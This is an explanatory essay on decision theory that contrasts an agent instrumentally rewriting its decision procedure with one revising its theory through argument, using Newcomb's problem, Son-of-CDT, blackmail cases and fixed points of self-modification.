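# Instrumental self-modification versus philosophical revision of one's decision theory

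## Two ways an agent's decision theory can change

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, a company or a computer program, should choose when it cannot be sure what its options will lead to. Under most theories, the agent should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the option's possible results, each weighted by its probability. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. This difference rarely matters in everyday choices, but it does when something is correlated with the agent's choice without being caused by it. The usual example is a prediction of that choice.

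An agent that follows one of these theories may later stop following it in two different ways. In instrumental self-modification, the agent replaces its way of choosing because its current theory ranks the replacement highest. In philosophical revision, the agent concludes from arguments that its theory was wrong and adopts another. An onlooker might see no difference, since the agent's choices change in both cases. Distinguishing the two requires a case where the theories disagree.

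### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), an agent faces two boxes, a transparent one holding $1,000 and an opaque one holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor with a record of being right 99% of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in the opaque box only if she foresaw one-boxing, and left before the agent chose.

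| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Suppose the agent cares only about the money. One way to compare the options is to ask how much an agent who takes each one can expect to have. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) works out the figure for one box, and the figure for two follows in the same way:

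- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

These are conditional expectations, calculated from the probabilities of what the opaque box contains given each choice. One-boxing has a much higher expectation than two-boxing, and with these prizes its expectation remains higher as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

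The argument for taking both boxes does not depend on the predictor's accuracy. If the million is there, taking both boxes gives $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If it is not, taking both gives $1,000 instead of nothing. The agent does not know whether the million is there, but nothing it does now can change that. Two-boxing therefore "dominates" one-boxing, meaning that it is better by $1,000 in every possible state of the world. Some people feel that a perfect predictor would break this argument, because the outcomes in which the prediction is wrong could then never occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the two-boxer's answer that an agent who takes one box and gets the million would still have done better by taking both.

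Both arguments look sound, and Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus. He recommends taking both boxes in any version of the problem that someone could actually set up, and one box if the predictor works by simulating the agent's thoughts, because the agent then cannot tell whether it is the original or the simulation.

### What each theory holds fixed

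To evaluate an act, an agent has to imagine performing it and decide how much of the rest of the world to imagine differently. The main decision theories differ on the second step.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) lets everything the act is evidence about vary with the act. The agent should choose the act that would be the best news. In the notation of Sjölander's *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), this is the act a with the highest E(U | A = a), the expected utility given that the agent does a. This calculation gave $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for two, so EDT recommends taking one box.

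Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act it expects to cause the best results, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. Sjölander writes this as the act with the highest E(U(a)), where U(a) is the utility that would follow if someone set the act to a from outside. Such an intervention cuts the links from the agent's character and history to its act, so only things downstream of the act change. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are not downstream, so the agent uses the same probability p that the box is full for both options. One-boxing is then worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, so an agent following CDT should take both boxes whatever p is.

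Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats a choice as the output of a mathematical function that the agent's reasoning computes. They illustrate this with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but if one correctly shows 7336, the other cannot correctly show anything else. On their account, a predictor who models the agent's reasoning is like a second calculator, so when the agent imagines a different output, it should also imagine a different prediction, while holding fixed everything that does not depend on that output. FDT therefore recommends taking only one box in Newcomb's problem.

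FDT differs from EDT in the smoking lesion problem, where a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a high risk of cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent who would enjoy smoking does not know whether she has the lesion. Smoking would be evidence that she is at high risk of cancer, so under standard EDT she should abstain. Under FDT, as under CDT, she should smoke, because a lesion does not model anybody's reasoning.

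Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, is a close relative of FDT. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, trace it to two ideas: the one about outputs just described, and choosing a policy, which is a complete plan for how to respond to each possible observation, using the probabilities one had before observing anything. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT that also chooses policies this way. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million. CDT and EDT now both recommend taking both boxes, while FDT and UDT recommend leaving the $1,000 behind, because agents with that policy usually find the million in the other box.

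FDT lacks a satisfactory general account of what would be the case if a fixed function had an output that it does not in fact have. Yudkowsky and Soares call this gap the theory's main drawback and regard it as a technical problem. The philosopher William MacAskill is more critical, arguing in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) that until someone fills the gap, we cannot tell what FDT recommends even in the examples its proponents favour. We can still distinguish the two kinds of change, because the theories give different advice when the predictor clearly models the agent.

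### Criteria and procedures

So far "decision theory" has meant two things, which can differ once an agent can change itself. One is a claim about what makes a choice rational, which philosophers call a criterion of rightness. Such a claim could be true even if nobody had ever acted on it. The other is a decision procedure, the method an agent uses to choose.

MacAskill explains the difference with chess. Checkmate decides who wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will play badly, and would do better with rules of thumb about openings and the value of a rook. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consequentialism (moral theories that judge acts by their results) gives a similar example about investing. A good investment is one with a high total return, but the best way to invest may be to buy an index fund rather than pick stocks by their expected return.

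The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel uses R_CDT for the claim that a choice is rational only if it is the one expected to cause the best results, and P_CDT for the procedure of always working out which act that is and doing it. The other theories are labelled the same way. Believing R_CDT does not commit anyone to running P_CDT, because adopting a procedure is itself an act, to be judged by its effects like any other. If some other procedure would cause better results, then under R_CDT people should adopt that one instead. Philosophers call a criterion self-effacing when, by its own standard, people should not use it as their procedure.

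In instrumental self-modification, the agent uses its existing criterion to choose a new procedure, without questioning the criterion itself. In philosophical revision, the agent's criterion changes first, and a new procedure normally follows as a consequence, since someone who comes to believe R_FDT has an obvious reason to start choosing differently. A program that runs P_CDT may hold no beliefs about rationality, so the definitions have to be extended slightly to cover it, by treating the standard it uses to compare possible successors as its criterion.

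### Two former two-boxers

Suppose Ruth and Colin both believed R_CDT, ran P_CDT, and took both boxes whenever they had the chance. Both now take one box, Ruth because she modified her own decision procedure and Colin because he changed his mind about R_CDT.

Ruth learned on a Monday that a predictor would examine her on Wednesday and offer her the boxes on Friday. She could also change how she would choose, perhaps with a drug, or by editing her own code if we imagine her as a program. She used R_CDT to decide whether to do so. If she stayed as she was, the predictor would almost certainly foresee two-boxing, and she could expect $11,000. If she first made herself a one-boxer, the predictor would almost certainly foresee that, and she could expect $990,000. These are the same two figures as before, but here they are causal expectations, because the change would come before the prediction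 and help cause it. The whole difference therefore counts in favour of the change under R_CDT, so by her own theory Ruth should have been willing to pay up to $979,000 for it.

A causal decision theorist modifies herself only when she expects the change to cause a better outcome. Yudkowsky and Soares describe one who can bind herself in advance either to one-boxing in Newcomb's problem or to giving up smoking in the lesion problem. She accepts the first offer because it raises her chance of getting a million dollars, and declines the second because it doesn't affect her chance of avoiding cancer. Soares and Fallenstein describe a program running P_CDT that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If the program leaves itself unchanged, it will defect and get 1. CDT recommends that it rewrite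 itself as a cooperator before the copying, because the copy will then inherit the change and the program will get 2.

People who accept R_CDT don't object to what Ruth did on Monday, but they disagree somewhat about what happens on Friday. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent may rationally cultivate a disposition to one-box, but her later act of taking one box is free and irrational. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that an agent who has truly bound herself makes no decision when the boxes arrive and only carries out a plan. Neither account describes Ruth as believing on Friday that one-boxing is the rational choice.

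The essay *Reframing LessWrong-Style Decision Theory as "Commitment Theory"* (2026), about the theories popular on the web forum LessWrong, illustrates this state of mind well. A traveller is dying in a desert, and a near-perfect predictor offers him a lift to the city only if it foresees that he will pay $1,000 on arrival. The traveller has made a general commitment to act in whatever way it would have been good to commit to beforehand. He pays at the cash machine, thinking that paying is obviously irrational but that he cannot bring himself to do otherwise.

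Colin changed his decision theory by reasoning, not by taking a drug. He noticed that people who believe R_CDT would pay a great deal to become one-boxers before the prediction, and this bothered him. He then read Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue that if it is rational to bind oneself to an act, it must also be rational to predictably act as though one had. After thinking about it for some weeks, he decided that R_CDT was false and R_FDT true, and he has taken one box ever since.

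Ruth and Colin both responded to the fact that becoming a one-boxer was profitable. For Ruth, this was a reason to become one, and she could act on it without drawing any conclusion about whether R_CDT was true. Colin treated it as evidence on that question. Philosophers dispute whether it is good evidence, and a causal decision theorist will say that Colin drew the wrong conclusion.

The two changes also work at different times. In Neal's statement of the problem, the agent has ample time to think in a deliberation room after the boxes have been filled, and may change its view. Colin could have changed his mind in that room, but Ruth had nothing to gain from rewriting herself there, because by then no rewrite could cause the million to appear.

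### Three tests

Suppose someone meets Ruth and Colin afterwards and knows only that both take one box. Three questions would help to sort them.

One difference is what each agent does when the prediction was made before the change. Suppose the predictor examines Ruth and Colin on Monday, Ruth rewrites herself and Colin does his reading on Tuesday, and the boxes arrive on Friday. Suppose too that the predictor can foresee these changes and is still right 99% of the time about Friday. On Tuesday, Ruth compares the procedures she might adopt. The contents of the opaque box are already settled, so a procedure that takes one box on Friday earns $1,000 less than one that takes both, whatever the box holds. She therefore writes in an exception for predictions already made. Soares and Fallenstein find more generally that the procedure CDT recommends adopting does well in problems of this type that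 begin after the change and badly in those that began earlier. Colin makes no exception, because he believes that a prediction based on his reasoning depends on how that reasoning comes out, whenever the prediction was made. So he takes one box and can expect $990,000, while Ruth takes both and can expect $11,000.

This test needs a predictor that models Colin's reasoning. MacAskill points out that someone might instead predict fairly well from nationality alone, if Scots tended to one-box and the English to two-box, or from a person's past record. On the most natural reading of FDT, Colin should then take both boxes, and the test would not distinguish him from Ruth.

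Ruth and Colin also judge past choices differently. Suppose each of them faced the boxes last year, took both, and went home with $1,000. Ruth does not think she chose wrongly, because the opaque box was empty and she would have gone home with nothing if she had taken it alone. Yudkowsky and Soares give this reply to Carl, their imaginary follower of CDT. If Ruth regrets anything, it is that she did not rewrite herself before the predictor made its prediction. Colin thinks he did choose wrongly, because if he had been reasoning his way to one box, the box would have been full. Ruth can describe her one-boxing this year in MacAskill's terms, as an irrational act that flows from a rational disposition, while Colin thinks one-boxing is simply rational.

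Their answers are weaker evidence than their behaviour. A thorough rewrite might have replaced Ruth's opinions about rationality as well as her habits of choice, particularly if a predictor could read opinions. Her successor would then condemn last year's two-boxing as sincerely as Colin does, although no argument had persuaded her. To detect this, one would have to know why she changed, or return to cases in which the prediction was made before the change.

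Would the change last if it stopped earning the agent money? Schwarz tests this with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. There are again two boxes, but now a demon has put a million dollars in the opaque one only if it found that the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's original problem. Everybody takes both boxes here, since there is no reason to leave one. Agents disposed to one-box in the original problem get $1,000, and those disposed to two-box get $1,001,000. If the world turned out to contain many such demons and no ordinary Newcomb predictors, Ruth would no longer have a reason to be a one-boxer. If she still judged by R_CDT, she would change herself back if she had the means, or regret the rewrite if it was irreversible.

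Colin might well become a two-boxer in that world. The demon's finding depends on what his reasoning would produce in the original problem, so R_FDT itself can favour two-boxing there. Or suppose, to borrow an example from MacAskill, that people burn followers of FDT at the stake. R_FDT then gives Colin an excellent reason to get rid of P_FDT as fast as he can. Neither case gives him a reason to think that R_CDT was true after all, because the demons and the stake affect which procedure is useful to have, and he changed his mind about which criterion is true. We therefore have to test which criterion each agent accepts, since an observer who watched only the boxes would see both agents switch back and wrongly conclude that Colin had never really been convinced.

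Suppose many agents start from CDT, EDT or FDT, and each can keep changing its theory indefinitely. They might all converge on one theory, or they might settle on different theories depending on where they began. If they change as Ruth did, they use the starting theory to evaluate every candidate replacement, and her exception for old predictions suggests that the starting theory influences which one they choose. If they change as Colin did, they can also question the starting theory itself. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, once a two-boxer, was eventually persuaded that even causal decision theorists should take one box. But which arguments an agent finds convincing may also depend on its starting theory. Which of the two processes could bring agents with different starting theories together, and which only carries the starting theory forward in a new form?

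## The view that self-modification keeps the marks of the starting theory

Soares and Fallenstein hold that agents with different starting theories would end up with different decision procedures after self-modification. An agent uses its old theory to choose its successor, the procedure it will have after the change. The old theory therefore determines what counts as an improvement, and some habits that an outsider would call plain mistakes are not mistakes under that theory.

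Soares and Fallenstein make this point in answer to the suggestion that programmers who aren't sure which decision theory is right might build a capable AI system on a doubtful one and let the system correct itself. They agree that a system following CDT or EDT would correct many of its faults, but argue that it would leave some alone and might even pay to keep one of them. The agent in their examples follows CDT exactly, which requires complete knowledge of the world and unlimited computation. Nobody could build such an agent, but a practical system that approximated CDT would approximate its behavior.

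### Scoring a successor

Since adopting a procedure is an act like any other, an agent with theory T adopts

the procedure s with the highest V_T(adopt s),

where V_T is the theory's ordinary way of evaluating acts.

The theories differ over the things that the adoption cannot cause, such as what a predictor did yesterday. Write k for one way those things might be, e for everything the agent knows when it chooses, and U(s, k) for the utility it can expect if it runs s and k is the case. Then:

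- CDT: V(adopt s) = the sum over all k of P(k | e) × U(s, k)
- EDT: V(adopt s) = the sum over all k of P(k | e, and the agent adopts s) × U(s, k)

A CDT agent uses the same probabilities for k whichever procedure it is considering, while an EDT agent lets them vary with the procedure, but only as far as its existing knowledge allows.

The selected procedure inherits this way of evaluating. It was selected because V_T ranks its choices highest, so if V_T gives no weight to some correlation, those choices give it no weight either. A procedure also chooses later procedures. If a successor would judge its own replacements by a different standard, V_T would rank the resulting choices lower, and the successor would score worse when the agent is deciding whether to adopt it. By its present theory, the agent does best to pick a successor that will keep using the standard that selected it.

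### Before and after the copying

Soares and Fallenstein show the effect with a variant of their copying example. At time t = 1 the program can modify itself. At t = 2 someone copies it. At t = 3 each of the two programs can modify itself, and at t = 4 they play a prisoner's dilemma. As before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 3.

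At t = 1, CDT again favours becoming a cooperator. If the program misses this chance, it can make the same rewrite at t = 3, with the same goals and the same game ahead of it. Let p be the probability that the other program will cooperate. If the program becomes a cooperator, it expects 2p, since it gets 2 when the other cooperates and 0 when the other defects. If it remains a defector, it expects 3p + (1 − p), or 2p + 1, which is 1 more for every value of p. Both programs make this calculation, decline the rewrite, and get 1.

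At t = 1, before the copying, the other program's code still depended causally on the rewrite. At t = 3, after the copying, it no longer does, so under CDT each program must hold the other's decision fixed while varying its own, even though the two run identical code and cannot decide differently. This calculation would be right for an outside programmer who could edit one program and leave the other alone, and Soares and Fallenstein agree that such a programmer should make the program defect. CDT has each program calculate as if it were in the programmer's position, though neither is.

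To secure the 2, the program also has to settle at t = 1 how its successor will evaluate later changes, not just how it will move in the game. Suppose the program made itself cooperate but went on judging rewrites by CDT. At t = 3 each copy would expect the other to cooperate, calculate that changing back would get it 3 instead of 2, and change back. Both would then get 1 again.

Soares and Fallenstein use the term "optimization target" for an agent's preferences together with its method of imagining what would happen if it acted differently. Under CDT this target drifts, because although the preferences stay the same, the agent imagines its alternatives afresh at each choice and holds fixed whatever it can no longer affect. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, written for the online encyclopedia Arbital, gives an example based on Newcomb's problem.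 Before the predictor arrives, an agent following CDT might pay $100, or even $100,000, for an assistant to stand by and threaten to shoot it unless it leaves the $1,000 behind. If it unexpectedly got the chance later, the same agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away, even if it believed that the predictor had foreseen the whole episode and left the opaque box empty.

An agent that can rewrite itself has an easier remedy than the assistant. According to Soares and Fallenstein, an agent following CDT at time t should modify itself so that from then on it always does what would have been best according to the causal alternatives it could construct at t. The resulting agent, Son-of-CDT, chooses based on what adopting its whole procedure at t could have caused, rather than on what its present act can cause.

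Ruth's exception for old predictions follows from this rule. In Arbital's version, an agent gains the power to rewrite itself at 7am and will face a Newcomb predictor at 9am. Its successor should take one box if the predictor scans the agent at 8am, and both boxes if the scan was at 6am. The predictor correctly foresees the agent's 9am procedure in either case, so only the timing of the scan matters. Likewise, the successor should cooperate with a clone made after 7am and defect against one made before, even though the older clone also rewrites itself at 7am and ends up with an identical procedure. The agent does not need a list of the problems it will meet, since one general rule covers them all. Yudkowsky and Soares also conclude that an agent following CDT should give it up for future dilemmas and keep it for Newcomb-like ones already under way.

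### One old prediction and one new one

A reader might doubt that an agent would write in such an exception. Suppose an agent following CDT can rewrite itself today. One predictor examined it yesterday and has prepared a pair of boxes. Another will prepare a second pair after examining it tomorrow. The agent will choose from both pairs next week. Each predictor is right 99% of the time, including about agents that rewrite themselves. The agent assigns probability p to yesterday's predictor having put the million in the first pair.

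| Procedure adopted today | Old boxes, by CDT | New boxes, by CDT | Total, by CDT | What such agents take home on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT (no change) | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $11,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $12,000 | $22,000 |
| Son-of-CDT | $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $991,000 | $1,001,000 |
| FDT | $1,000,000 × p | $990,000 | $1,000,000 × p + $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

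By CDT's reckoning, Son-of-CDT is worth $979,000 more than no change, and exactly $1,000 more than FDT.

An agent following CDT has a small but sufficient motive to write the exception, which is the $1,000 in the transparent box. The usual objection is that it has no motive, because today it is choosing what to become rather than choosing boxes, and yesterday's predictor could foresee that choice too. On this view, an agent that wants money should become a follower of FDT, since agents that do so usually find the old box full and take home nearly $2 million. The last column supports the claim about what these agents earn, but an agent following CDT does not choose by that column. Followers of FDT do better with the old boxes because the predictor foresaw FDT and put in the million, and nothing the agent does today can cause that to have happened. The million therefore has the same probability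 in every row of the column for the old boxes, and the agent's choice affects only whether it also gets the $1,000.

The agent need not be ignorant of anything. It may know everything in the last column, have foreseen its own decision as well as the predictor did, and be nearly certain that the old box is empty. In that case p is about 0.01, and Son-of-CDT is still ahead by $1,000. The objection would succeed if the rewrite prompted yesterday's predictor to look again and refill the box, because then the rewrite would cause the million to be there. But the box's contents would then depend on a new prediction.

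### Retro Blackmail

With Newcomb's boxes, the exception costs the agent a prize. Soares and Fallenstein also describe a case in which somebody could use the exception to rob the agent. The case is a variation on a simpler blackmail. In the simpler version, a researcher known for honesty can predict perfectly what an agent will do from its source code. The researcher has written a computer virus that would cost a wealthy artificial agent and the researcher $150 million each. Once the virus is released, only a payment of $100 million from the agent will deactivate it. The researcher dislikes risk and will release the virus only if confident that the agent will pay. An agent following CDT does pay once the virus is out, because $100 million is less than $150 million. But if the agent can rewrite itself before the researcher obtains its code, CDT recommends becoming an agent that refuses, and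 then the researcher never releases the virus.

In the Retro Blackmail problem, the researcher already has the agent's original code. The agent knows this and gets a chance to patch itself, so that it would refuse to pay, before the researcher decides about the virus. The researcher takes this into account by using the original code to predict whether the agent will patch itself, in effect running a copy of the agent and watching what it does.

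An agent following CDT treats the copy's decision as independent of its own. If the copy takes the patch, the researcher holds the virus back, and the real agent loses nothing whether or not it is patched. If the copy declines, the researcher releases the virus. An unpatched agent then pays the $100 million ransom, while a patched one refuses and loses $150 million. So the patch never helps, and its expected cost is $50 million multiplied by the probability that the copy declines. Soares and Fallenstein note that this probability could consistently be 1, depending on how one draws the causal graph, and that the agent would then pay $49 million to prevent the patch. With the ransom, it would lose $149 million in total, which it calculates is $1 million less than it would lose with the patch. An agent disposed to take the patch would have lost nothing, because the researcher would have foreseen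 its refusal.

The calculation assumes that the agent is sure it is the real agent and not the researcher's copy. Under that assumption, better foresight does not help. Soares and Fallenstein argue that the agent would decline the patch even if someone offered it before the researcher had obtained the original code, because the patch would not change that code. They also find that a version of CDT that chooses whole policies instead of single acts, as UDT does, but still evaluates them causally, refuses to pay in the simpler blackmail but pays in Retro Blackmail.

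A causal decision theorist can accept all of this and reply that the agent made the best of a bad position. Whether the result counts against CDT as a criterion of rightness and how often anyone could exploit such an agent in practice are separate questions. The case is evidence against convergence because the agent has complete control over its own code and understands the problem, yet still turns the repair down.

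### Correlations that appear after the change

Whether a prediction was made before or after the agent adopted Son-of-CDT only roughly determines how the agent treats it. In Retro Blackmail, the researcher might read the original code years after the agent rewrote itself, and the agent would still pay.

Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Ben Garfinkel have disagreed about how this point applies to one case. Bensinger imagines a woman who adopts Son-of-CDT at twenty and later has to decide whether to join a group of like-minded friends in voting. Each would rather stay at home unless the others vote. On his account, she gives weight to the likeness that developed in the summer after her birthday, when they spent time together and came to think alike about voting, but not to the likeness that comes from having grown up together with the same teachers. Garfinkel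 doubts that she would count even the likeness from the summer, because she modified only herself, and that does not make anybody else vote.

Under CDT's rule for choosing successors, the answer depends on how the summer made them alike. In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose that by adopting a cooperative procedure at twenty, she raises the other player's chance of cooperating from p to p + d, where d includes only what her adoption causes. A cooperative successor then expects 2(p + d) and a defecting one expects 2p + 1, so CDT favours the cooperative successor only if d is greater than one half. If her friends came to think as she does because she persuaded them, d might be that large. If she and her friends picked up the same ideas from the same book, d is zero, however closely their choices match afterwards.

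So Garfinkel is right about correlations that arise after the change without being effects of it, and Bensinger's example works only where she helped cause the convergence. Arbital's *Son of CDT* is nearly right that the successor acts as if it controlled whatever is both logically correlated with its choices and causally downstream of its creation. But a predictor might be downstream of the creation in some irrelevant way, such as having heard about it on the news, and still base the prediction on an old scan. The exact test is whether the prediction would have been different if the agent had adopted a different procedure, with everything the adoption cannot affect held fixed. A clone built at 8am from a scan taken at 6am fails this test, even though the clone was built after the change.

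Garfinkel adds a case in which someone other than the agent chooses its decision procedure. A designer who believes R_CDT is about to build twin AI systems and wants both to do well. The designer should make them cooperate, since the design will shape both of them. But if one of the twins came into existence running CDT and could then rewrite itself, it should make itself a defector, because its rewrite would not affect its twin. The designer and the twin therefore select different procedures, even though they apply the same criterion to the same game.

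### What EDT's successor keeps

Soares and Fallenstein say briefly that EDT is unstable under self-modification for similar reasons. That is true, but EDT leaves different marks on its successor. Another of their blackmail problems, which they use against EDT, shows these marks.

In Evidential Blackmail, an artificial agent has invested in a company whose chief executive may be about to resign over a scandal. The agent sees a 0.4% chance of this and would lose $150 million if it happened. An honest researcher, again a perfect predictor, finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message if there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or if there is a scandal and the agent would not pay. The message explains this arrangement and asks for the money. Paying does not affect whether there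 is a scandal.

Before any message arrives, the agent can compare the two policies:

| Policy | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay if the message comes | Message comes, agent pays $100 million | No message, agent loses $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Refuse if the message comes | No message, agent loses nothing | Message comes, agent loses $150 million | $0.6 million |

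By EDT's own standard, refusing is better by $99.6 million, but an agent following EDT pays once it has received the message. It then knows that either it will pay and there is no scandal, or it will refuse and there is one, so paying is evidence of a $100 million loss and refusing is evidence of a $150 million loss.

If the agent can rewrite itself before the message comes, it should therefore become an agent that refuses. Once the message has arrived, making itself refuse this one would be evidence of the scandal, just as refusing would be, and EDT ranks that as worse than paying. The agent should then adopt a procedure that pays this time and refuses every such message in future. Like the successor of a CDT agent, its successor makes an exception, but this exception is for something the agent already knew.

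The positions are reversed for old predictions. Suppose the agent in the two-prediction table follows EDT and has not looked inside the old boxes. If it adopts a one-boxing procedure, that is evidence that yesterday's predictor foresaw one-boxing and put in the million. The agent therefore scores the three procedures as shown in the last column, and it expects an exception for yesterday's prediction to cost $979,000. But if the old opaque box was open and the agent has seen the million, its choice of procedure can no longer be evidence about the contents, and its successor should take the extra $1,000.

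The same rule gives the following results, with UDT included for comparison. The results for an EDT agent depend on the agent treating its own choice as evidence about what a predictor foresaw.

| Position of the agent when it rewrites itself | CDT's successor | EDT's successor | UDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction already made, contents unseen | Takes both boxes | Takes one box | Takes one box |
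| Prediction already made, million already seen | Takes both boxes | Takes both boxes | Takes one box |
| Prediction still to come from a scan of the successor, which will see the million before choosing | Takes one box | Takes one box | Takes one box |
| Retro Blackmail, researcher's decision not yet known | Would pay | Refuses, so no virus comes | Refuses, so no virus comes |
| Evidential Blackmail, message already received | Refuses | Pays | Refuses |

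CDT's successor differs from UDT where the agent could no longer cause the prediction, and EDT's where the agent had already learned something that its choice would otherwise have been evidence about. The two successors do opposite things in the two blackmail cases, so they do not differ only in how closely they match UDT.

The successor that an EDT agent chooses can also keep the agent's beliefs about whose choices are correlated. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* gives an example in which Alice and Bob each choose a program to act for them. Each program can then pay $1 to send the other side $10. Alice follows EDT and can deploy either a program that always keeps its dollar or one that runs an updateless version of EDT. She thinks there is a 50% chance that Bob will deploy an updateless program too. Two updateless programs would almost certainly make the same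 choice, so Alice's updateless program would treat sending the money as evidence that it has a 50% chance of receiving $10. That chance is worth $5 and sending costs $1, so the program would send the money.

Alice nevertheless deploys the program that keeps its dollar. She believes that her choice of program is no evidence about what Bob or his program will do. She expects $5 from Bob's side whichever program she deploys, so she thinks the updateless one would spend $1 for nothing. Her successor would resemble Bob's, but the resemblance would arise only after her choice, and her choice gave her no evidence of it.

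If Alice thought instead that she and Bob were likely to choose alike, she would want a program that sent the money, provided that her choosing it raised the probability of Bob doing the same by more than ten percentage points. Finnveden concludes that EDT's successor tries to benefit the agents its parent was correlated with, and may spend resources to find out who they were. Long after the change, it could still be investigating how alike Alice and Bob were when they chose. Finnveden expects this to hold generally but does not prove it, and sets aside cases in which agents can predict or observe one another. If Alice and Bob could each see which program the other had deployed, the updateless program would be much better.

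### More than one fixed point

A decision procedure is a fixed point if an agent using it to choose a decision procedure would choose to keep it. This property is easy to satisfy, so agents that keep modifying themselves could settle on different procedures. Arbital's introduction gives the example of an agent that always chooses the option that comes first in the alphabet. Given a choice between Alphabetical Decision Theory, Causal Decision Theory and Logical Decision Theory (Arbital's name for the family that includes FDT and UDT), it would choose Alphabetical Decision Theory, which it already uses.

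UDT is a fixed point for better reasons. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches a proof of this for UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a complete policy all at once. For any policy that includes a rewrite, there is another that never rewrites anything and does, at each point, what the rewritten agent would have done. If payoffs depend only on how an agent behaves and not on how it arrives at its behaviour, the two policies have the same expected utility, so no policy with a rewrite can be strictly better than every policy without one. The paper calls this condition on payoffs a fairness assumption. Some such assumption is unavoidable, since an environment could always punish agents for not rewriting themselves.

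The result does not extend to every version of UDT. UDT 1.0 chooses its response to each observation separately, so it can settle on a worse outcome than it could have had. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that must press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased before the second. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it expects its other self to press red, it presses red as well. It would then have an incentive to rewrite itself as UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues also find their theorem for UDT 1.1 unsatisfying, because it describes an agent that works out its entire policy in a single calculation, which no powerful agent could realistically do.

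The theorem shows that an agent already following UDT 1.1 has no reason to switch to another theory. It does not give agents following other theories a reason to adopt UDT 1.1, and a similar argument can show that an agent running Son-of-CDT has no reason to switch either. Arbital notes that if Son-of-CDT creates further agents, all of them will attach the same importance to the moment when the original agent first wrote the code. An agent running Son-of-CDT judges every later replacement by what the original adoption could have caused, and its own choices are already the best by that standard. Given a fairness assumption like the one above, no replacement can score higher. The same argument applies to EDT's successor, with the parent's knowledge at the time of the change in place of its causal position.

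Agents that start from the same theory can therefore end up with different policies. Suppose two agents have the same goals and the same CDT code, but one can rewrite itself on Monday and the other only on Wednesday. A predictor scans both on Tuesday and presents the boxes on Friday. The agent that changed on Monday takes one box, since its adoption of Son-of-CDT could influence Tuesday's prediction. The other changed after the scan, so it takes both boxes. From Wednesday on, both agents run Son-of-CDT and can rewrite their code however they like, but neither will ever find it worthwhile to adopt the other's cutoff date.

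UDT removes the date but still depends on the agent's starting probabilities. Demski and colleagues discuss counterfactual mugging, a case in which a perfect predictor tosses a coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $100, provided that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that starts with a 50% probability of heads expects to gain $45 from a policy of paying, so it pays even after seeing heads. An agent that starts at 95% expects to lose $4.50 from that policy, so it refuses. Each agent's policy is best given its own starting probabilities, so neither has a reason to rewrite itself into the other.

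## The view that those marks rarely matter

Two agents with different decision procedures act differently only when they face a problem on which the procedures disagree. Several writers think such problems will be rare, or that agents can arrange to avoid them.

Ben Garfinkel is one of them, at least when it comes to designing artificial agents. He compares R_CDT with R_UDT, his label for the claim that an act is rational only if the procedure that would do best over an agent's lifetime would have chosen it. It isn't obvious to him that designers who accept different criteria should build different systems. In the version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a designer who accepts R_UDT builds a system that leaves the $1,000 behind because she thinks that choice is rational. A designer who accepts R_CDT thinks the choice is irrational, but he builds the same system because the predictor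 will examine it, and a system that leaves the $1,000 behind will usually find the million.

As with Garfinkel's twins, a system that starts with CDT and rewrites itself later may choose differently from its designer. But if it rewrites itself as soon as it starts running, before anyone has examined or copied it, CDT should lead it to adopt roughly the procedure that a designer who accepts R_CDT would have given it.

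### Holding out for $9.99

In a 2018 Facebook exchange with Yudkowsky, the AI safety researcher Michael Cohen said he thought it more than 99% likely that things would go well for humanity if people built a superintelligent agent that used causal decision theory (CDT) and was aligned, meaning it had the goals its makers wanted. He knew that the agent would soon replace its decision procedure, and he trusted the replacement too. He later argued that if a system's code affects the world only through the system's actions, CDT is the best thing to put in it. If the code matters in other ways, for instance because others will read it, the best program depends on the details of the world, and a CDT agent can work out that program and install it.

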